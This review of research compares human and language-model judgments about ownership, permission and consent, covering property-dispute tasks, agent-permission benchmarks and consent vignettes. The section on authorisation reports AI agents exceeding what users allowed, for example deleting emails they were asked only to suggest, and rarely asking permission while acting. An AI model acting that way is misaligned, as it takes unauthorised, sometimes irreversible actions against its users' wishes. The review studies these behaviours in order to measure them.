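*People's Judgments About Classic Property Law Cases* (2015) tested members of the public on ten court cases about found objects. In one, a man finds a ring and takes it to a goldsmith, who removes the jewel and keeps it. All 56 participants said that the finder owned the jewel rather than the goldsmith. When they imagined that the person who had lost the ring turned up, 84% gave the jewel to that person. Their answers fit the rule from the original 1722 English case, that a finder can keep a thing against everyone except its rightful owner. Participants were more divided about a customer who found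 an envelope of money on a shop floor. Nobody came back for it, and 75% gave it to the customer and 25% to the shopkeeper.

People's ordinary judgments about ownership only partly follow the law. *Ownership Dilemmas* (2017) tested three legal principles that govern disputes between finders and landowners. Participants favoured the finder more often in a public space than in a private one. But they did not favour the finder more when the object lay above ground rather than below it, and the evidence was mixed on whether they favoured the finder less when the finder was working for the landowner.

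Someone who makes a thing usually has a strong claim to it, even if another person had the materials first. Casiraghi, Faigenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Social Validation Influences Individuals' Judgments about Ownership*, asked 359 adults to choose between two characters with successive claims. In one story, X discovers some material and Z makes something out of it. Given only those facts, 87% said the object belonged to Z. More people sided with X when Z knew about the discovery (28%) than when Z did not (9%), and when many people had seen the discovery (25%) than when nobody had (2%). Telling people about the discovery made no reliable difference.

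The maker's claim also depends on how much the work is worth. *Not by labor alone* (2014) found that participants gave a finished piece to the artist more often if the artist's labour had made the materials more valuable. Li and Dong (2023), in *How you get it matters*, varied both the value and how the maker got the materials. In one story, someone turns another person's ten-yuan plastic cup into a speaker worth either 11 or 10,000 yuan. The 148 Chinese students sided with the cup's owner somewhat less often at the higher price, but the price made no difference if the maker had stolen the cup. The students no longer favoured the owner if the maker had found the cup after the owner lost it.

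There is no single human standard for judging a model. *The effect of creative labor on property-ownership transfer* (2010) found that creative work influenced preschool children's ownership judgments more than adults'. Li and Dong cite research in which Japanese adults were more inclined than British adults to assign ownership of a modified object to the person who modified it, and another study in which Chinese adults favoured the original possessor.

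### A hundred points to divide

Xiao and colleagues based their test, the Competing Ownership Attribution Task, on grounds like these. Each scenario has two to four claimants, and the respondent divides 100 points among them, giving more to those with stronger claims. The 42 scenarios cover 13 types of dispute under five headings.

| Heading | Types of dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First acquisition | Interrupted acquisition; finds on another person's property | A worker tilling someone's field digs up a jar of old coins |
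| Transfer | Unauthorised sales to honest buyers; gifts whose purpose fails | A borrower sells a friend's music box to a stranger |
| Possession and care | Lost things that others keep; long occupation; things a couple shared; things one person owned and another cared for | One partner buys an orchid and the other tends it for years |
| Origins and contributions | Making things from another's materials; growth and mixing; joint contributions; produce that crosses a boundary | A walnut falls from one neighbour's tree onto the other's land |
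| Group property | Property of a group that splits or dissolves | A dragon-boat team splits in two, and both halves have a claim to its flag |

Xiao and colleagues recruited 109 people in China and excluded one who failed an attention check. In August and September 2026, they gave the same scenarios, in Chinese, to 24 model configurations, five times each. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They asked both people and models for their own judgment and told the models not to rely on legal rules. The task therefore measures the everyday idea of ownership, which overlaps with the legal one but differs on points such as buried objects.

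To compare two answers, Xiao and colleagues used the *total variation distance*. Write p and q for the two answers, with the points turned into shares that add up to one:

d(p, q) = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

In one scenario, A gives B a bundle of wild grass, and B weaves it into a rabbit. A typical person gave B 90 points and A 10, while a typical model gave B 80 and A 20. Each claimant's share differs by 0.10, so the distance between the two answers is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. Moving ten points from one claimant to the other would make the answers identical, and the formula halves the sum so that each moved point counts only once. The similarity of two respondents is one minus their average distance over all 42 scenarios.

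### More agreement among models than among people

The average similarity was 0.698 between a model and a person and 0.700 between two people, so the answers in both kinds of pair differed by about 30 points per scenario. Two different models had an average similarity of 0.829, a difference of about 17 points. Xiao and colleagues averaged each model's five answers, which could make models look more alike than they are, but pairs of models were still more similar than the other pairs when the researchers analysed the answers separately.

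Models also divided the points more evenly than people, who more often gave nearly all of them to one claimant. *Normalised entropy*, which measures how even a split is, is 0 when one claimant gets everything and 1 when all claimants get the same. Models averaged 0.788 and people 0.506. With two claimants, these averages correspond to splits of about 76 to 24 for models and 89 to 11 for people.

Xiao and colleagues then looked at whether the answers to each of the 42 scenarios clustered. Models' answers formed a single cluster, indicating a shared judgment, in 28 scenarios, and people's did in 18. People's answers split into several distinct clusters in 14 scenarios, compared with five for models. Answers were scattered in the remaining nine scenarios for models and ten for people. No scenario split both people's and models' answers into several clusters. The table gives the most central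 answer in each cluster for six of the disputes.

| Disputed thing | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit woven from another's grass | The weaver | 90 | 80 |
| Sword forged from another's iron | The maker | Two camps, 14 and 70 | 70 |
| Tent that a couple shared | The partner who bought it | Two camps, 51 and 100 | 70 |
| Amber that a wave washed away | The person who later picked it up | 100 | Two camps, 40 and 70 |
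| Cottage with a long-term occupier | The earlier owner | 89 | 45 |
| Piano donated for a music class that never took place | The donor | 85 | Two camps, 15 and 60 |

The models agreed with each other about the sword and the tent, while people were divided. On the sword, the models sided with the larger group of people. On the tent, they took a position between the two groups. Some people thought the tent belonged almost equally to both partners and others thought it belonged entirely to the buyer, but the typical model gave the buyer 70 points.

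The models split into two camps over a piece of amber. One person digs it out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and someone else finds it nearby. The typical human respondent gave all of it to the second person. Both camps of models gave the first person a substantial share, and one camp gave that person more than half. A well-known American case, *Pierson v. Post* (1805), supports the human answer. The court awarded a fox to the man who stepped in and killed it rather than to the hunter who had been chasing it, because pursuit alone did not make it the hunter's.

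Models can agree with each other and still change their answers when asked the same question again. Answers from different models differed only about 1.8 times as much as the five answers a single model gave to the same question. The settings that control randomness varied between configurations, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from unstable judgments and how much from random sampling.

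Models' distributions of answers were closest to people's in disputes about origins and contributions, and furthest from them in disputes about transfer. Qwen 3.8 Max was closest overall.

### Changing the material, the neighbours or the thing

Xiao and colleagues also compared related scenarios, such as disputes between a maker and a supplier of materials over the grass rabbit and over a gold necklace. Both people and models gave the supplier a stronger claim when the material was more valuable, but the models' shift was about half as large. The maker's share was 43 points lower for the necklace than for the rabbit among people, and 21 points lower among models.

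When neighbours or other outsiders had come to regard a later holder as the owner, that holder gained 16 points from models but lost 4 from people, compared with scenarios without this recognition. In the cottage scenario, for example, the owner has the papers, but someone who thought the cottage was abandoned has lived there and repaired it for many years. The models' answer has parallels in research and law. In the experiments by Casiraghi and colleagues, witnesses strengthened a claim, although they had watched the first claimant rather than the second. Many legal systems also allow a person to become the owner of land by occupying it openly for a long time.

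In another set of scenarios, one person owns a thing and another looks after it. Models gave the carer of a companion robot a larger share than people did. People gave the carer of a plant 11 points more than the carer of a robot, whereas models gave the plant's carer 4 points less. This may be because models treat the robot as more alive than the plant, but the comparison is exploratory, and the robot and the plant differ in many other ways.

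Dogs appear in two kinds of dispute, which makes them a useful test of consistency. When a couple separates, both people and models gave the partner who had mainly cared for the dog a larger share than they gave a partner who had merely shared the use of an object, and the difference was about the same for both. When someone finds a lost dog and cares for it for years before the owner reappears, people again distinguished strongly between caring for the dog and keeping a lost object, but models did so much less. Models seem to give less weight to caring for an animal when the carer is a stranger to the owner.

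### Different from people, but not necessarily inconsistent

A model can differ from people and still be consistent. If it lowers the maker's share by 21 points when the material changes from grass to gold, it may be applying a consistent rule that gives work more weight than most people do. A model that copied people exactly would also copy any inconsistencies in their judgments. The similarity of 0.698 therefore doesn't measure how consistently models apply the concept of ownership.

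To test for consistency, a researcher has to know whether a change in the story *should* affect the answer. In some legal systems, the value of the material matters. Under German law, for example, a person who makes a new thing out of another's materials normally owns it, but not if the work is worth much less than the materials. A model applying that rule should shift towards the supplier at some point between grass and gold, and would lack sensitivity if it never did. If the rule always favoured the maker, the same shift would be a failure of invariance, because the material should make no difference. Xiao and colleagues asked for intuitions, so no rule determines whether the answers should shift.

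Even with a rule, the scenarios would be hard to interpret because several details change at once. Weaving grass and working gold differ in the skill required, the product and the price of the material. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons cannot isolate any single cause. Li and Dong's cup scenario is better suited to this purpose, since the speaker stays the same and only the cup's price changes. The results for the changes in context are also averages over 24 configurations, so an average fall of 21 points could come from every model falling by 21, or from half of them falling by 42 and the rest not changing.

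The larger gap is that the task almost never tests the consequences of ownership. If a model gives 70 points to the partner who bought the tent and 30 to the other, the split doesn't determine whether the buyer may sell the tent without asking, or whether the other partner may take it camping. In the grid of grounds and consequences, the task fills only one extra column, headed "who owns it?".

The music box case comes closest to an exception. A lends the box to B, who pretends to own it and sells it at a normal price to C, an honest buyer. If A still owns the box, A has the same immunity Anna had when a neighbour tried to sell her canoe. Answers varied widely among both people and models, but people favoured A more than models did. Legal systems also differ on such sales, and some protect the honest buyer, so a low score for A is not necessarily a mistake.

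Psychologists have tested both how people decide who owns an object and what they think may be done with it. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* found that American adults sharply disagreed about some simple transfers of ownership. Some seemed to judge by what the parties intended, and others by who physically held the object. Differences in these judgments predicted which acts participants would accept, such as using, altering, controlling or destroying the object, even in an experiment that never mentioned ownership. Xiao and colleagues did not test for this link in models.

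### Whether agents ask before they act

The consequences of ownership matter most when a model does something to other people's property. AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks, now delete files, send emails and buy things. If a model judges that a photograph belongs to Anna, it should get Anna's permission before deleting it, or at least have some reason to think she has already agreed. Xiao and colleagues suggest testing whether ownership judgments guide what models do in such cases.

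Two papers give reason to expect a mismatch between how models say disputed property should be divided and how they divide it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines a *judgment-action gap* for moral questions as the difference between what a model, as an observer, says would be right in a situation and what it does when placed in the same situation as the agent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply once they work as autonomous agents.

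In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) found a similar gap for permission. Its 156 short scenarios involve things such as files, calendars and purchases. In one, the user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent could move a picture to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Pochampally first showed ten models a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. For 48 of the scenarios, the models then received the task itself and simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question.

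All ten models chose to ask less often when doing the task than when judging it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of its attempts at the task. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

The cause is uncertain because the two settings differ in several ways. When models judge, the prompt gives them a specific action and a list of options that includes asking for permission. When they act, they have to come up with the action themselves, and the prompt doesn't mention permission. Presentation alone can have a large effect. Pochampally put the same 48 questions to the models in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Models that answered more consistently when a question was repeated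 also tended to shift less between formats.

Most of the scenarios come in matched pairs that differ in one feature, which makes them suitable for testing how sensitive models are to that feature. For example, the agent might move a meeting after the user has asked it to, or after the user has only asked it to check the calendar for conflicts. Every model's approval rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user had not requested the action. Among the three human annotators, the share of votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%. The models responded less, and less uniformly, to whether an action was reversible or how much was at stake, and hardly at all to whether other people would see the result.

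Three of the models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled what to do, so they can evidently follow a stated rule about permission. They have difficulty noticing that a limit applies when nobody mentions it. *NormAct* (2026) reports something similar for systems that plan the actions of robots and other embodied agents. It counts a planner as following an unspoken social norm only if the norm changes the plan, for example by adding a wait or a request for permission. With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, descriptions of the scene and cues about the norms that applied there improved compliance more than general norms did.

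### Being able to act is not permission

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied what agents do when nothing prevents them from exceeding their instructions. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done so and expanded them into 286 tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The simulated computer leaves the forbidden action technically possible, because being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. The agent can finish every task without exceeding its instructions.

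Zhang and colleagues ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, inside three kinds of agent software. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one configuration of GLM 5.3. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks in which the forbidden action directly harmed safety or privacy in one version but not the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action caused this harm and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. An owner's claim doesn't depend on harm, since a stranger who walks across someone's land without consent trespasses even without damaging it. A test that records only harm would miss more than a third of all the oversteps they observed.

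Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the field of work. Asking probably helps directly, because the simulated user refused any proposal that went too far. But the agents chose when to ask, so they may also have asked more often in tasks where they were already less likely to overstep.

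Neither benchmark shows whether an agent's conduct depends on its view of who owns what. In both, the user's request sets the limit, so an agent could stay within it by reading instructions carefully, without any concept of ownership. To test the link, a researcher could have one partner in the tent dispute tell an agent to put the tent up for sale, then ask the same model in separate conversations who owns the tent. If the model usually names the other partner, the agent should check with that partner before listing the tent, regardless of whether that partner bought, inherited or sewed it.

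### Ability, duty and legal power

The question of whether someone "can" sell a thing is ambiguous, because "can" may refer to physical ability or legal power. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) separates the two formally. The paper does not test language models, but its example shows that a test of an owner's powers would need to distinguish physical ability from legal power.

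An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has a contractual power to sell them for the owner. If the broker goes bankrupt, a creditor can seize the goods. The example is loosely inspired by a dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego, and it simplifies the law by assuming that the broker's power to sell ends with the bankruptcy. Marino and colleagues track what each person can physically do separately from the powers and duties they hold. They call the arrangement *aligned* when it meets two conditions:

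- Anyone who is able to do something also has the legal power to do it.
- Anyone who has a power or a duty to do something is able to do it, now or at some later stage.

These conditions can fail in three ways in the example. If the broker goes bankrupt before selling, the broker loses the power to sell but can still hand over the goods for cash. If the broker sells the goods first, the broker formally keeps the power to sell but has nothing left to sell. If the creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell them, the broker has a duty that is impossible to perform.

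Marino and colleagues prove that changing the rules in their framework never changes what anyone is physically able to do. If they don't restore the bankrupt broker's lost power to sell, they can stop the broker from selling only by removing the ability itself, for example by taking away access to the goods. They can end the leftover power and the impossible duty by adding a rule. Similarly, cancelling an AI agent's authority to sell does not remove its access to a shop's sales system, so the agent has to take account of the change itself, or someone has to revoke its access.

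This ambiguity affects how researchers should word their questions. If a model answers that the bankrupt broker "can" sell the goods, the answer may mean only that the broker still has access to them. A clearer prompt would state the rules, describe the broker handing the goods to a buyer for cash, and ask whether the broker was allowed to do this, whether the buyer now owns the goods, and whether the original owner is entitled to demand them back.

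## Consent: what defeats it and what it permits

The broker could sell the goods because their owner had agreed to it. If the broker had lied to get that agreement, a lawyer would ask whether the owner had consented, and the answer would help to decide whether the sale was wrongful. The best evidence on models concerns what counts as consent and comes from a story about a shop clerk who lies to a customer. Experiments on sexual offences and privacy come closer to testing the consequences of consent, but most of them vary something else.

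### When a yes does not count

On the textbook view, people consent only if they agree knowingly, competently and freely. Lies prevent knowing agreement, dementia or heavy drinking prevents competent agreement, and threats prevent free agreement. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers 2020) traces the rule about lies through American cases. Nineteenth-century courts held that giving someone poisoned chocolates was as much a battery as forcing the poison down their throat. In 1888, a New York court held that John De Leon had kidnapped a young woman who willingly boarded a ship to Panama, because he had promised her a job as a governess but meant to put her to work in a brothel.

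Courts do not always treat deception as defeating consent. They have treated drug suspects who let in undercover police officers as consenting to the visit. By a 2007 count that Sommers cites, only seven American states treated every kind of fraud as defeating consent to sex.

Common-law judges have often distinguished between lies about the activity and lies that only supply a reason for agreeing to it. A doctor who touches a patient sexually and passes it off as an examination is lying about what the activity is. This is *fraud in the factum*, and it defeats consent. Falsely claiming to be single to get someone to agree to sex is *fraud in the inducement*, which often leaves consent valid. In contract law, a lie about what a document is can make the contract *void*, so it never binds anyone. A lie that induces someone to sign usually makes the contract *voidable*, so it remains valid until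 the deceived person cancels it.

### What people make of deceived consent

Sommers asked whether the public shares the textbook view of consent. Jurors' own idea of consent can matter in court. At Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault, the jury asked for the legal definition of consent, and the judge told them to decide for themselves what it meant.

In each of Sommers's scenarios, one person has a deal breaker, and the other knows this and lies about it to get them to agree. American adults recruited online rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The table shows one scenario from each of five fields.

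| Field | The lie | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Frank tells Ellen, who refuses to sleep with married men, that he is not married | 100 | 77 |
| Surgery | A surgeon tells a patient that insurance will cover an optional operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police search | Officers who are looking for guns say they are looking for drugs | 58 | 82 |
| Medical and scientific research | An investigator lies about the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
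| Contract | A seller tells buyers that a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |

Participants disapproved of the liars. They gave Frank 13 out of 100 for likeability and 85 for the wrongness of what he did, yet 32% gave Ellen's consent the maximum score and only 12% rated it below 50. Swapping the characters' genders made no significant difference. The lowest consent ratings came from an extreme case in which a man lied about having HIV. They averaged 49 when he infected his partner and 54 when he did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

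Sommers then gave the five scenarios in the table to a nationally representative sample, of whom 231 passed an attention check, and found no significant difference between the fields. As a group, people seem to treat deceived consent in much the same way across these fields. But each participant rated only one scenario, so the similar averages do not show that any one person would judge all five alike.

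People might also have meant only that Ellen said yes. To rule this out, Sommers tested whether getting a yes by deception changes what people think should happen to the deceiver. In one experiment, 101 participants read about Sophia, who is about to have ankle surgery. Her surgeon could fix a bunion on her other foot at the same time, but she wants this only if her insurance will pay, and it won't. Half the participants read that the surgeon tells her the truth, she refuses, and he operates on the bunion anyway. The other half read that he lies, she agrees, and he operates.

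The average consent rating was 42 after the lie and 8 after the refusal. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment if he had lied (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if he had ignored a refusal (6.2), and they were less inclined to call the operation a battery after the lie. When they had to vote as jurors, however, 60% called it a battery after the lie and 69% after the refusal, a difference that was not statistically significant.

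A similar experiment about sex gave a clearer result. Emily tells her boyfriend John that he may wake her by having sex with her only if he has tested negative for Zika, a virus that can spread through sex. He has not taken a test. Participants rated the sex as more consensual if he lied about this and she agreed than if he admitted it and she refused (4.8 against 2.6 out of seven). They were also less willing to punish him when he lied (3.5 against 4.9).

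In a further study, participants did not treat agreement as valid consent when someone obtained it through threats or intoxicants. Their judgments matched the textbook view of coercion and incapacity but departed from it on lies.

### A camera sold as a bicycle

Sommers also compared two kinds of lie. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip. He cares little about the product, which he plans to give to charity. In one version, the clerk tells an *essential lie*, saying that the product is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but tells a *material lie*, saying that the purchase will earn points when it will not.

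Participants thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but they thought he had consented more fully in that version. These judgments make sense together if consent attaches to the thing itself, though they would seem paradoxical if consent protected what people care about. A customer who agrees to buy a bicycle has not agreed to buy a camera, but one who agrees to buy a camera and gets one has agreed to that purchase, although for a false reason. Sommers points out that judges draw nearly the same line between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement.

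In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated this experiment with eight then-current models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Arbel treated each new session as a separate participant because a model reached through its programming interface keeps no memory of earlier sessions.

Most of the variety came from 202 invented people. One prompt told the model to play Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old married Hispanic woman with a high-school education, Democratic leanings and an IQ of 102, and to answer from her perspective, not its own. Arbel randomly assigned each invented person to one of the two lies and had all eight models play that person. In each session, the model rated from 1 to 7 whether the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him. Arbel then repeated the experiment without the invented people, bringing the total to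 3,232 judgments.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, according to people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent, according to models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

The models' figures come from the sessions with invented people. Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after the lie about the points, and seven rated that lie as mattering more. If each model were equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least seven going in a given direction would be 9 in 256, or about 3.5%. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but developers train them on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from eight unrelated sources.

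The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose consent ratings barely differed between the lies. When the prompt gave the models no character to play, seven of eight again rated consent higher after the lie about the points, but the exception was GPT-5 Chat. For these two models, the distinction therefore depended on whether the prompt included a character.

The effect was also smaller in models, whose consent ratings rose by about a third of a point between the lies, compared with a full point for people. Both model averages are far below the midpoint of 4, which suggests that models usually rated both customers as not having consented. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models cautious about finding consent. Another possibility is that they mostly follow the textbook view that a serious lie defeats consent, and the distinction between the lies shifts their ratings only slightly. A plain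 yes-or-no question might have shown almost no difference between the lies.

### A concept, an imitation or a memory

Arbel's experiment cannot show whether models have absorbed the ordinary view of consent or learned a legal rule that matches it. Arbel concludes that they have absorbed the ordinary view, because a model that only recited legal doctrine would have given the opposite result. On Arbel's account, doctrine treats a lie as worse for consent the more it matters to the victim. But doctrine also includes the rule about fraud in the factum. Arbel cites a statement of this rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which makes consent ineffective if someone obtained it by misrepresenting the essential character of the conduct. A model that had learned this rule would also find less consent when the clerk sells a camera as a bicycle.

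It also cannot exclude recall. Sommers published her results in 2020 and printed the scenarios in an appendix, so both may be in the models' training data. Arbel acknowledges that some leakage is possible. Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing the two versions, but a model that recognises the scenario could still reproduce the published answer for the version it was given. New stories would make recall less likely. For example, a customer might order a mirror only to qualify for free delivery of something else, and the shop might lie either about the delivery or about whether the item is a mirror.

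If recall is not the explanation, the models could have a stable concept of consent or could be imitating people who lack one. Sommers's results don't settle whether people have a stable concept either. Lay people seem to follow a recognisable rule about the clerk's lies, but similar lies about insurance produced an average consent rating of 67 in one surgery scenario and 42 in Sophia's. The two groups of participants differed, and Sophia was unconscious during an operation on her other foot, so the gap has several possible explanations.

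Bagchi (2023), in *Consent and Disagreement*, argues that even a single person does not apply one version of the concept throughout. Bagchi identifies four points on which "consent" is ambiguous:

- whether consenting to something shows that the person endorses it, or only that they allow it;
- how much information, understanding and thought must lie behind the consent;
- how long it lasts, and whether it survives a change of circumstances;
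- whether it relieves the other person of responsibility for any harm that follows.

According to Bagchi, people fall back on whichever version of consent they can use with the facts they have, rather than settling these points first. Bagchi models this on the *availability heuristic*, by which people judge how likely something is from the facts that come most easily to mind. The person who gives consent knows their own reasons and expectations, while the person who receives it may know only that the other said yes.

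Bagchi gives the example of Christopher Martorella, who agreed in November 2019 to buy a house under a contract that did not depend on his getting a mortgage. His wife was applying for one when the pandemic delayed the bank, and she was in hospital with COVID-19 when the sale was due to close. He could not pay on time and lost a deposit of more than $180,000. Martorella did not think he had agreed to buy the house whatever happened to his family, but the sellers thought he had, and a Massachusetts court agreed with them.

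This is a philosophical argument about people, and Bagchi reports no experiment that tests it. But it suggests one for models, because whoever writes a vignette decides which facts the model has. A story that describes what the buyer hoped for invites a fuller idea of consent than one that mentions only a signature. A researcher could put all the facts in every prompt but tell the story once from the buyer's side and once from the sellers'. If the model's answer about consent changed, it would have failed a test of invariance in the way Bagchi describes for people. Arbel's experiment does not vary the point of view, so it cannot show whether models do this.

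### Consent and what a court would enforce

In the experiment with the clerk, Arbel did not ask what the customer could do next, such as return the camera or get his money back. Another of Arbel's experiments comes closer to the consequences of consent. A consumer discovers a $2.99 fee on every payment, although the seller said in person and in a flyer that there would be no fee. Only the fine print of the contract allows it. Arbel asked the same eight models how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. The questions came from a study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, who had asked them of lay people and people with legal training.

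All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest. Lay people and legally trained people had both given the same order, so it doesn't show which group the models resemble. In the size of their ratings, five models were closer to the lay people and three, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were closer to the legally trained group, but that split could easily have arisen by chance.

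A model is not necessarily inconsistent if it expects a court to enforce a fee to which the consumer only half consented. Courts often hold people to contracts they signed without reading, because a signature can bind someone to a term they never knew about. Here, though, the seller had also denied that there was a fee, which may allow the consumer to avoid paying it.

If models link consent to enforcement, they should rate a court as less likely to enforce the fee when they rate consent lower. Arbel did not vary the story, so the averages cannot show whether this happens. Someone could use Arbel's published data to check whether sessions with lower consent ratings also had lower enforcement ratings. A better test would add a version in which the seller mentions the fee openly. If that raised the consent rating but not the enforcement rating, the model's answer about enforcement would not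 depend on consent.

### Sexual offences

In criminal law, consent often decides whether an act was an offence. It also has to last throughout the act. A person who agrees to sex and then wants to stop has withdrawn consent, and someone who carries on by force commits an assault, just as they would if the person had never consented.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, varied these facts. In each version of a vignette, Alicia meets Michael at a party, and the evening goes one of three ways: they talk and it ends normally; he assaults her; or she consents to intimacy, then wants to stop, and he forces her to continue. Liu gave the versions to five models in separate chats and aimed for ten valid answers to each.

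The models rated how trustworthy and moral Alicia was, on nine-point scales that Liu combined into one score. They did not judge whether she had consented or whether Michael was guilty. Liu was testing for a bias that earlier research had found in people, who tend to think better of someone after she has been the victim of a crime. In the human results that Liu used for comparison, the bias raised a victim's score by 1.1 points if she had never consented, but by only 0.2 if she had consented at first.

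Liu found no such penalty for earlier consent in the models. The evidence is limited, because only two versions of ChatGPT 5 rated Alicia after both kinds of assault. Both gave her 9.0, the maximum score, each time. The faster version also gave her 9.0 when nothing had happened to her. Because the scores were already at the maximum, they could miss a small difference in how a model evaluates Alicia across the scenarios.

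The other three models produced no valid rating for the assault without earlier consent in up to 30 attempts. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the version in which Alicia first consented, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated neither assault. Liu suggests that models may treat the assault without any consent as more harmful. If so, their responses would depend on a difference that should not affect whether Michael committed an assault. Safety filters that react to particular words could also explain the refusals, since the two endings used different wording.

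In *The biased co-counsel*, Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026) had ChatGPT-5 act as the defence lawyer for a client accused of rape under the Greek Penal Code, which now makes consent central to the offence. Across 90 runs, they varied whether the accuser was a woman, a man or a transgender woman and kept the rest of the case, including the facts about consent, the same. They then analysed the arguments in each defence.

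The test varied the accuser's identity, which has no bearing on what counts as consent, and the model's arguments changed with it. To explain why the accuser might be lying, the model tended to portray women as emotionally vulnerable in relationships, men as calculating opportunists, and transgender women as having an ideological agenda. It also often ignored the current rules on consent and relied on older ideas about how a real victim would behave.

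However, a defence lawyer has to argue for the client, so a model in that role may point to an accuser's behaviour because it could persuade a court, without treating it as proof of consent. Giving the model the same case in the role of judge would provide better evidence about its concept of consent. So would changing the facts, for example by adding a threat or a clear refusal, and checking whether the verdict changes.

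Sommers's story about Emily and John would suit such a test because it varies whether John gets agreement by deception or gets none, and people rate both consent and punishment. They rated punishment lower where they found more consent. Neither Liu nor Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos measured both judgments in a model.

### Privacy and the flow of information

Consent has a smaller role in privacy than cookie notices might suggest. Much research on models and privacy relies on *contextual integrity*, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting, rather than as secrecy. For example, it is appropriate for a patient's doctor to receive the patient's test results, but not to pass them to the patient's employer.

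A full description of an information flow has five parts: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the condition under which it passes, called the *transmission principle*. That condition can be the subject's consent, but it can also be confidentiality or a particular purpose, such as treatment.

Consent may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient. American doctors can share medical records for treatment, and must report certain diseases to the authorities, even if the patient objects. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, warn researchers against reducing the theory to one of its parts, for example by treating privacy as control and checking only whether the subject agreed.

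A test of how models apply consent in health privacy law has to include cases where consent should make no difference. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records to a specialist who is treating her, to a public health office that requires a report, or to a company that wants to sell her vitamins. Under American law, the hospital needs her consent only for the company. Testing all three cases would catch a model that always requires consent, and so wrongly blocks the specialist, as well as one that never requires it and lets the company have the records.

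*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell when a flow of information is legal. Its more than 6,000 cases draw on American health privacy law, the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and American civil liberties litigation. The models had to say whether the law permitted what happened, prohibited it or did not apply. Li and colleagues split the transmission principle (the terms on which information is shared) into purpose and consent when they labelled the cases.

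With a simple prompt, the best scores were 92% on the GDPR cases (GPT-4o-mini), 89% on health privacy (DeepSeek R1) and 78% on the AI Act (QwQ-32B). The GDPR score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "prohibited" would score 78%. Li and colleagues took the 2,462 prohibited cases from real disputes and the 675 permitted ones from material such as company privacy policies, so a model would do better still just by telling the two kinds of source apart.

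Li and colleagues also gave the models the correct labels for each case, including who sent the information and whether there was consent. This improved their answers, most of all on health privacy and civil liberties cases, and adding the text of the relevant law improved them further. But the models received all the labels at once, so the improvement could have come from knowing about consent, knowing who the recipient was, or having a tidier summary of the case. The experiment therefore does not show whether adding or removing consent changes a model's answer.

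Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) studied disclosure in conversation in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*. One model played a person with private information, such as a bank account number, and another tried to get that information. The researchers varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it. For example, a buyer on an online marketplace has to give a delivery address after paying. The delivery team is entitled to the address, but someone from the retailer's marketing team is not.

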